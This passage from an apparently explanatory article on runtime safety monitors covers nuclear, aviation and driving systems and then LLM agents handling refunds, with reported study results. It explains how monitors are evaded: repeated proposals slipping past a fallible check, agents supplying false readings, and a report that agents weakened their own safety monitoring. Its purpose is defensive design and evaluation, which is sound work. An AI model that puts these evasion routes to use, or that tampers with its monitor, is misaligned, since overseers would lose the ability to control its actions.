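Littlewood and Rushby found a way round the problem for very simple monitors. The idea came from assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two components can shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it could plausibly be called fault-free, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

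For such a simple component, assessors can ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously, instead of how often it fails. A component with no such fault is *perfect* in this sense, and one that may have none is *possibly perfect*. If *A* is the complex component and *B* the simple one, the argument is:

1. The system fails only if *A* and *B* fail on the same demand.
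2. A perfect *B* never fails, so the system can fail only if *A* fails and *B* is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect *B* fails every time *A* does.
4. Whether *B* is imperfect is a permanent fact about its design. It is the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether *A* will fail on this one, and we can multiply the two probabilities.

P(system fails) ≤ P(*A* fails) × P(*B* is imperfect)

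Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because the third step already assumes the worst about them. But a monitor improves the bound only if it has some chance of being perfect. The monitor in the cyclist example is known to miss dangers, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the bound is one failure in 1,000 demands, the same as with no monitor. Most learned monitors would not improve the bound either. If testing reveals even one failure in *B*, Littlewood and Rushby require developers to replace the whole component.

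The two probabilities need different evidence. For *A*, developers can run random tests that match the demands of real operation, with a reliable oracle to judge the results. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, where 95 per cent confidence requires roughly 30,000 tests without a failure. For *B*, they want a formal specification of the critical properties, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such numbers.

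Assessors' doubts about the two components can still be connected. If *A* fails a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then they will trust *B* less as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, treat this as a problem that the bound leaves open. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts, together with real common-cause failures, into a single probability *C*:

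P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P(*A* fails) × P(*B* is imperfect).

If *A* fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that *B* is imperfect, the product is 1 in 100,000. Adding *C*, also 1 in 100,000, gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If assessors could justify 1 in 10,000 for both *A* and *B*, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total just over 1 in 100,000. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000.

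Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* offers another way to handle connected doubts, with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 per cent confident that *A* fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that *B*'s probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million. The remaining 15 per cent of doubt is large for such a strong claim.

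### Needless interventions

Littlewood and Rushby also account for false alarms, by adding up the cost of missed dangers and needless interventions per hour of operation:

risk ≤ *c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *N* × *P*₂).

The first half covers missed dangers. *F* is the controller's rate of dangerous failures, *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one, *M*₁ is the rate of failures from shared parts, and *c*₁ is the cost of each failure. The second half covers needless interventions. *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause them, *N* is their rate if it has such a fault, *M*₂ is their rate from shared parts, and *c*₂ is the cost of each one.

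If *N* is one per 1,000 hours and *P*₂ is 1 in 1,000, the monitor's own faults cause an average of one needless intervention per million hours. This average can mislead a fleet operator because all the vehicles run the same program. Most probably no vehicle ever intervenes needlessly, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every vehicle does so once per 1,000 hours.

A program without faults can still enforce a bad rule. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the main instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor had triggered an automatic reset because its rule treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data buses had failed, but the roll rates were real. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design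 for this job, because implausible data were such a poor sign of a failed bus.

The opposite mistake contributed to a fuel emergency in February 2005. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One still counted as healthy even though its commands no longer reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the rule was meant to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and should cause few false alarms.

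### A better driver, a less effective monitor

Developers can measure a good but imperfect monitor's *coverage*, the fraction of the controller's dangerous failures that the monitor prevents from causing harm. Suppose a car may have at most one accident per million kilometres. Demonstrating this directly with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million kilometres without an accident. The car also meets the target if the controller creates a hazard at most once in 10,000 kilometres and the monitor handles at least 99 per cent of hazards. About 30,000 kilometres without a hazard would support the hazard rate, and about 300 simulated hazards, all handled, would support the coverage. Developers could then update the controller and repeat only the 30,000 kilometres.

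*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tests whether coverage stays the same when the controller changes, as this shortcut assumes. The study used CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller was a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, and the researchers saved five versions of it during training. The monitor was the same for all five. It used its own laser sensor, contained no learned parts, and braked when an obstacle came too close for the car's speed.

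Each version drove 2,400 trips, made up of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor, and allowed emergency braking only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Three of the five versions show the pattern:

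| Traffic | Controller version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 when each drove alone, but 18 per cent more often when each had the monitor. A developer who combined version 5's crash rate with the coverage measured for version 2 would have underestimated the accident rate by an average of 39 per cent across the four traffic levels.

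Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, so a larger share of the remaining hazards was too hard for the monitor. This explains the drop in coverage, but it cannot on its own make the car less safe. Over 100 kilometres in the heavier traffic, version 2 would cause 69 crashes and the monitor would prevent about 52 of them, leaving 17. Version 5 would cause 51 and the monitor would prevent about 31, leaving 20. Training must therefore also have added some crashes that the monitor could not prevent. In normal traffic, the number of crashes left barely changed, so the lost coverage did almost no harm there.

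Two measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), *safety gain* and *residual hazard*, separate these effects. In the heavier traffic, the safety gain fell from 0.52 to 0.31 crashes prevented per kilometre, while the residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Developers need the residual hazard to decide whether to release an update.

The drop in average coverage, from about 75 to 58 per cent, looks too large to be chance. Chance could explain the 18 per cent rise in accidents, because each version drove only 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip. But accidents rose from version 2 to version 5 at all four levels, which makes chance less likely. All five versions came from a single immature controller that crashed every few kilometres, and the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result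 as proof that the effect can occur, but do not say how common it is. Nobody seems to have replicated it with a more capable car.

### When the controller can ask again

Some controllers propose a command and try another if the monitor rejects it. Others generate many candidates and use the best one that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing several commands in these ways can let an unsafe one past a monitor that seems accurate.

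Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time, and every command the controller proposes is unsafe. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of *k* proposals is

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 40 per cent for 10 proposals and 92 per cent for 50. The controller needn't be trying to deceive the monitor. Whenever the monitor recognises a command as unsafe, the controller proposes another, so the only unsafe commands that reach the motors are those the monitor misjudged. If the monitor makes the same error on every proposal, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case the probabilities add up, and 20 proposals are enough to make a mistake certain. To keep the total at 5 per cent over 50 proposals whatever the pattern, the monitor may accept each unsafe command at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

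A more robust monitor works out the whole set of permitted commands before it checks any proposal. In the wall example, the safety filter allowed an acceleration of 0.5 at 2 metres per second and 8 metres from the wall. If the true distance could be anything from 7 to 9 metres, the filter must use 7, which lowers the limit to 0.25. It then refuses every request above that limit, however many the controller makes. The monitor makes a mistake only if the wall is closer than 7 metres, and repeated requests do not make that more likely.

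Wan and colleagues prove that this is the right thing to control. Whatever the controller does, the probability that it gets an unsafe proposal accepted is at most the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe command, and a controller that exploits every error reaches that limit. If the set follows from the state estimate by a fixed calculation, the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

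Γ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range, and η is the probability that the proof about the machine and its fallback does not hold. Developers could even replace the controller during a run without changing this bound. A bad controller would only make the monitor refuse commands and use the fallback more often.

The guarantee requires that the controller has no other way to reach the actuators and cannot bypass the check, for example through a rule that waives it when the controller reports high confidence. Γ must also cover the whole run. If developers know only that the estimate is wrong at most once in 1,000 steps, the bound is useless after 1,000 steps. As with falsified sensors, the monitor cannot distinguish two states that produce identical readings. If it permits a command 90 per cent of the time in the state where the command is safe, it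 will permit that command just as often in the state where it is dangerous.

Development can also select for mistakes the monitor misses, if developers repeatedly discard controller versions that set it off and keep the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this effect as possible in principle but probably minor. The driving simulation gives some reason for caution, because coverage fell there without any deliberate selection against the monitor.

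### What an update leaves intact

Hobbs and colleagues argued that engineers need not verify a monitor again when the controller changes. This is true of a proof that covers every possible command, but not of a coverage figure measured with one particular controller:

| What the safety argument relies on | What survives a new controller | What developers must check again |
|---|---|---|
| A proven set of permitted commands | The safety bound | How often the fallback takes over |
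| A possibly perfect monitor | The monitor's probability of imperfection | The controller's failure rate and any newly shared parts |
| Measured coverage | Neither the coverage nor the combined accident rate | The controller and monitor together |

Even a proven set holds only while the machine stays the same. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle driving among ten obstacles with a shield that always kept enough distance to brake. They then changed the vehicle's mass and braking force. When the brakes became much weaker, the old shield allowed collisions. Entering the new values into the shield eliminated collisions in every configuration they tested, while retraining the controller often made little further difference. The simulation had no noise and gave the shield exact values,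 which would not be available for a worn brake on a real car.

### How a safety case should argue it

The main claim in a safety case for a car with measured coverage should be about the whole car, and should name the versions of the controller and monitor it applies to. It could, for example, state a maximum accident rate under specified conditions. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) strengthen such cases by listing *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and answering each with evidence or further claims.

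One defeater for a monitored car would be that the new controller's remaining failures are ones the monitor cannot handle. Developers could answer it by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios, with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did. Another would be that one fault could disable both the controller and the monitor. Answering it calls for an analysis of everything they share and an explicit figure for the remaining risk. A third, suggested by Flight 903, would be that the monitored quantity is a poor sign of the danger. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rules directly from the safety case, because software can meet all its detailed requirements while the aircraft runs out of usable fuel.

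Retesting the whole system after every update is expensive, so researchers are looking for ways to reuse old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines evidence from past and new driving by assuming that the new conditions, such as a different season, are no worse than the old ones. To use this method for a new controller, developers would need to justify assuming that the monitored car is no worse with it than with the old one. Showing that the controller improved when tested without the monitor is not enough, as version 5 of the simulated driver demonstrated.

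The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish false alarms from missed detections. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how an assessor's confidence in a monitor should recover after a single error. In one calculation, an assessor who knew which of the two errors had occurred needed about a thousand times as much error-free operation as one who knew only that there had been an error. The less detailed record therefore led to a much more optimistic conclusion. To tell the two apart, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done without braking, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. The results also apply only between significant software updates, so a developer who releases a new version every month may never collect enough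 driving with any one version.

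## Does the design work for software agents?

A car obeys the same laws of motion after its software is updated, but nothing comparable stays fixed for agents built on large language models. These agents do office work, programming and customer service by calling other programs, known as *tools*. A single call can send an email, delete a database or pay out money.

Suppose an online shop uses such an agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up customers and orders, issue refunds and send emails. Under the shop's policy, it must verify a customer's identity before opening an order, take the refund amount from the order, and send the money to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The parts of a monitored robot have counterparts here:

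| Part | Robot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Driving software | Language model |
| Actuators | Motor and brakes | Tool calls that change something |
| Sensors | Distance and speed sensors | Tool results, logs and database records |
| Safety invariant | Distance to the wall above zero | No refund to an unverified customer |
| Preventive intervention | Dropping a command to accelerate | Refusing the refund call |
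| Corrective intervention | Braking | Reclaiming a wrong payment |
| Fallback | Emergency stop | Passing the case to an employee |

The stopping-distance calculations do not apply to software agents. The vehicle approaching the wall could get only a little closer between two checks, so its monitor could work out when to brake. Nothing limits how much a software agent can change in one call, so it can go from a harmless state to an empty customer database without passing through any warning states. But an agent waiting for an answer usually does no harm while it waits, so a monitor between the agent and its tools can wait to intervene until the last call before the harm.

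The monitor also has access to only part of the state. It receives what the tools return, but another employee may change the order a moment later, and the customer may be lying. Many calls can't be undone, so the monitor often has only one chance to intervene.

### Rules for a refund

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the refund agent could be:

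- trigger: the agent is about to issue a refund;
- condition: no identity check has succeeded;
- response: stop.

The monitor can also respond by asking a person, running a fixed action such as starting the identity check, or having the language model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering is the least dependable of these because it relies on the same model that just made the mistake.

The rule above has a gap. A customer could pass the identity check and then ask for a refund on somebody else's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a monitor with a notation for the order of calls and the data that connect them. In simplified form, the refund rule becomes

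∀*t*: refund(*t*) ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: verified(*t*′) ∧ customer(*t*′) = owner(*t*).

This means every refund needs an earlier successful identity check, and the verified customer must own the order. Before each call, a solver adds the call to the record of the run and looks for a continuation that would satisfy all the rules. If none exists, Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model generate another. With openly available models, Agent-C can check a call while the model is still writing it and go back a few words instead of starting again.

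Formal rules can still differ from the policy they are meant to express. Kamath and colleagues give a rule that allows a refund if the payment method matches the original or its name contains "gift_card". The policy requires an *existing* gift card, but the rule does not check that the card belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool would have to.

Language models can write the rules, with mixed results. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87 per cent of risky programs in a test, but one of its rules for a household robot banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. In Kamath and colleagues' retail test, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as well as handwritten ones. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of translations into a formal planning language kept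 the intended meaning. A person who knows the policy should therefore review the rules before the shop uses them.

### Forecasts and plans

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), also known as Pro2Guard, estimates the chance that a run will stay safe. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no questions, which for the refund agent might be whether it has verified the customer and whether it has opened the order. It counts how often each situation leads to each of the others in recorded runs, and uses these counts to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe one. If 20 of 100 recorded runs that opened an order before verifying the customer went on to pay an unverified customer, the estimated chance of staying safe is 80 per cent. The monitor would then intervene when the agent opens the order if its threshold were 90 per cent, but not if it were 70 per cent.

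A monitor hardly needs such a forecast for a refund, because it can refuse the payment. Forecasts are more useful when danger builds up between calls. Wang and Wei's example is a household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on. They tested the method on household robots and self-driving cars, not on refunds.

Another approach is to check the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. In Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe, the agent writes its plan as a kind of flowchart. A proof tool then checks three things:

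1. Every call meets the conditions that its tool requires.
2. The plan cannot get stuck halfway.
3. Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. The second check resembles the requirement that a state be recoverable. For example, a refund agent might cancel an order and then find that it isn't allowed to pay the refund, leaving the customer worse off. The check can detect this problem before the agent cancels the order. The third check covers duties that a monitor cannot enforce just by refusing calls, such as sending a confirmation after every refund.

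The agent might not follow its plan, so Soteria also checks each call while the agent works. If Soteria blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which permitted steps remain.

### What the tests found

The four systems faced different tasks and used different language models, so their results are not a ranking:

| System and test | Violations without and with the monitor | Tasks completed without and with it | Added delay |
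|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% of tasks, depending on the hazard; none | 59%; 54% (safe tasks only) | About 1 ms per check |
| Agent-C, 115 retail tasks, Qwen3-32B | 62% of tasks; none | 26%; 53% | 147 s per task, averaged with airline tasks |
| ProbGuard, household robot, asked to reconsider | 41% of runs; 14% | 59%; 48% | Under 50 ms per check |
| Soteria, 50 airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% of tasks; none | 52%; 88% | Typically 2.7 s of planning per turn |

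For Agent-C and Soteria, a completed task counts only if the agent broke no rule.

In the Soteria tests, the researchers used the same formal rules to block calls and to count violations, so a mistake in a rule would affect both. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The counts of zero violations therefore show only that the monitor enforced its rules whatever the language model did.

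Kamath and colleagues ran a more independent test, in which simulated customers attempted 17 forbidden things in the shop, such as diverting a refund to a different account. They listed in advance which calls would count as harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out five of the 17 without a monitor and none with Agent-C, although its instructions contained the policy in both cases. They also tested DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. With Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard let the agent break the policy in 23 per cent of ordinary retail tasks, and the agent completed only 10 per cent of those tasks.

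AgentSpec's developers also gave a programming agent 750 requests covering 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Human inspectors judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged 91 per cent. The rules were written specifically for these 25 kinds of risk, so they could miss new kinds more often.

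ProbGuard's results depend heavily on how it intervenes. When it stopped the robot at a threshold of 90 per cent, instead of asking the model to reconsider, unsafe runs fell to 3 per cent but completed tasks fell to 10 per cent. With self-driving cars, a threshold of 30 per cent caused no false alarms on safe drives, but 50 per cent caused them on three-quarters of those drives and 70 per cent on all. Wang and Wei had only 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. They calculated that guaranteeing the household estimates to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

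### Old readings and invented ones

A database can record exactly whether the shop has refunded an order, without the noise of a distance sensor. But the record may change after the agent reads it and before the agent pays the refund.

Databases often give each record a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose the agent reads order 5490 at version 17 and prepares a refund. Meanwhile, an employee refunds the order by hand, which raises the version to 18. A monitor that allows the payment only if the order is still at version 17 prevents a second refund. But if the employee only adds a note, the version also rises to 18, and the monitor blocks a valid refund.

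Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem with 16 operations on a real database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data just before the agent's write, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not, and compared three checks:

| What the check requires at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that caused a block | Safe outcomes overall |
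|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 29% |
| This record has not changed | 80% | 38% |
| The conditions for a safe write still hold | 0% | 74% |

None of the three checks let an unsafe write through under the conditions Zheng and colleagues had declared. For the refund, the third check would be "pay only if nobody has refunded this order", made in the same database operation as the payment. Its familiar weakness is that somebody has to list the conditions. When the researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, all five got through.

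The check and the write must also be a single operation. When the monitor checked before writing and the change happened between the two steps, it allowed unsafe writes in 45.5 per cent of cases, the same as with no check.

The agent can also supply a false reading. In one version of the test, the monitor took the expected version number from the agent's request. In 44 per cent of its requests, a small model called Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. If it wrote 18 instead of 17 and a harmful change had just raised the record's version to 18, the check passed. This let unsafe writes through in 14.7 per cent of Phi-4-mini's decisions, and in 4.9 per cent of decisions across the three models in the main test. When the monitor kept its own note of the version the agent had read, no unsafe writes got through. A monitor should therefore take its readings from the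 database and never from the agent.

Soteria applies a similar rule to refund amounts, which must depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent cannot invent a figure. The rule checks where the number came from but not the arithmetic. A refund of twice the ticket price would pass because it also depends on the lookup, so a separate rule has to check the amount.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

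A software agent may be able to edit the file that contains its monitor's rules, whereas a robot's driving software cannot rewire its own brakes. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a monitor where its agent cannot change it. For the refund agent, the shop could give the payment password only to the monitor, so that the agent could request a refund but could not pay one itself.

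Designers also have to decide what happens if the monitor crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) adds checks to an airline agent. If one of these checks crashes, the tool call goes ahead. This avoids needless blocks, but for payments, refusing the call would be safer, since a refund can usually wait.

### Blocking, asking and undoing

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that takes both a reversible and an irreversible action. A user's newly entered appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The user can move the meeting back but can't undo the disclosure.

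Doshi and colleagues propose finding such hazards by asking what each person affected could lose, then sorting the agent's actions into four groups. The monitor blocks some actions, requires others, allows a third group without asking, and refers the rest to a person. Here it would block the agent from putting private details in an email, require it to message everyone whose meeting has moved, and ask the user when the details might be needed. This depends on labels that mark data as private. So far they have checked the idea only in a formal model.

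Asking about everything does not work well, because people get used to the prompts and stop reading them. Whether to ask depends on what the question costs and how much it could save. If an employee's time costs £1 per question and a wrongful refund would lose £200, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a wrongful refund exceeds 0.5 per cent. For a £5 refund the threshold is 20 per cent. (Both figures assume that the employee would notice the problem.)

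Undoing works best for changes that stay inside a system the shop controls, such as an edited file with a saved copy. Even there, restoring yesterday's database would erase the changes other people made today. The shop can only offset a payment with another action, such as asking for the money back, and the customer may already have spent it. A monitor designed to correct mistakes afterwards therefore needs a record of which calls it can reverse, and for how long.

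An agent may also repeat an action because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. If the payment service pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again and pay twice. Programmers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique identifier and having the service ignore repeats, which is often much easier than getting the second payment back.

### When blocking an action is not enough

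Checks can help an agent finish its work. Reddy and colleagues studied airline tasks in which the booking tools accept any correctly written request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. They added four checks that read the database before each change and, if they reject a call, return the reason to the agent. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61 to 72 per cent, but they did not repeat that test.

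One check, which tested whether a booking qualified for cancellation, accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5 per cent of the time. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests, the checks added little.

Dantas and colleagues describe a study with a very different result. Its monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. According to the survey, this finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

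The two results are compatible because blocking a forbidden change keeps the database correct, but the task succeeds only if a permitted route exists and the agent finds it. Even in the tasks where Reddy and colleagues' checks blocked something, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only a third of the time, up from 14 per cent. A verified plan can supply the missing route, which probably explains much of Soteria's improvement on airline tasks. But on a set of file and document tasks, Soteria reduced the share that Claude Opus 4.6 finished from 30 per cent to 19, while raising the share it finished without breaking a rule from 12 per cent to 19. In five repeat runs of the airline test, with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, Soteria's success rate was 51 per cent and AgentSpec's was 48, a difference that could be chance.

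Agents can also reach a bad outcome through steps that each look acceptable. In one unmonitored run, a customer wanted to cancel two flight bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, apparently because business tickets qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark counted this as a complete success. Soteria's monitor would have required a check that the customer had not already flown, but its published eligibility rule accepts any booking that a lookup shows as business class, so the agent could have satisfied it by looking up the upgraded booking again. Preventing this would require a rule about the ticket the customer held at the start of the conversation.
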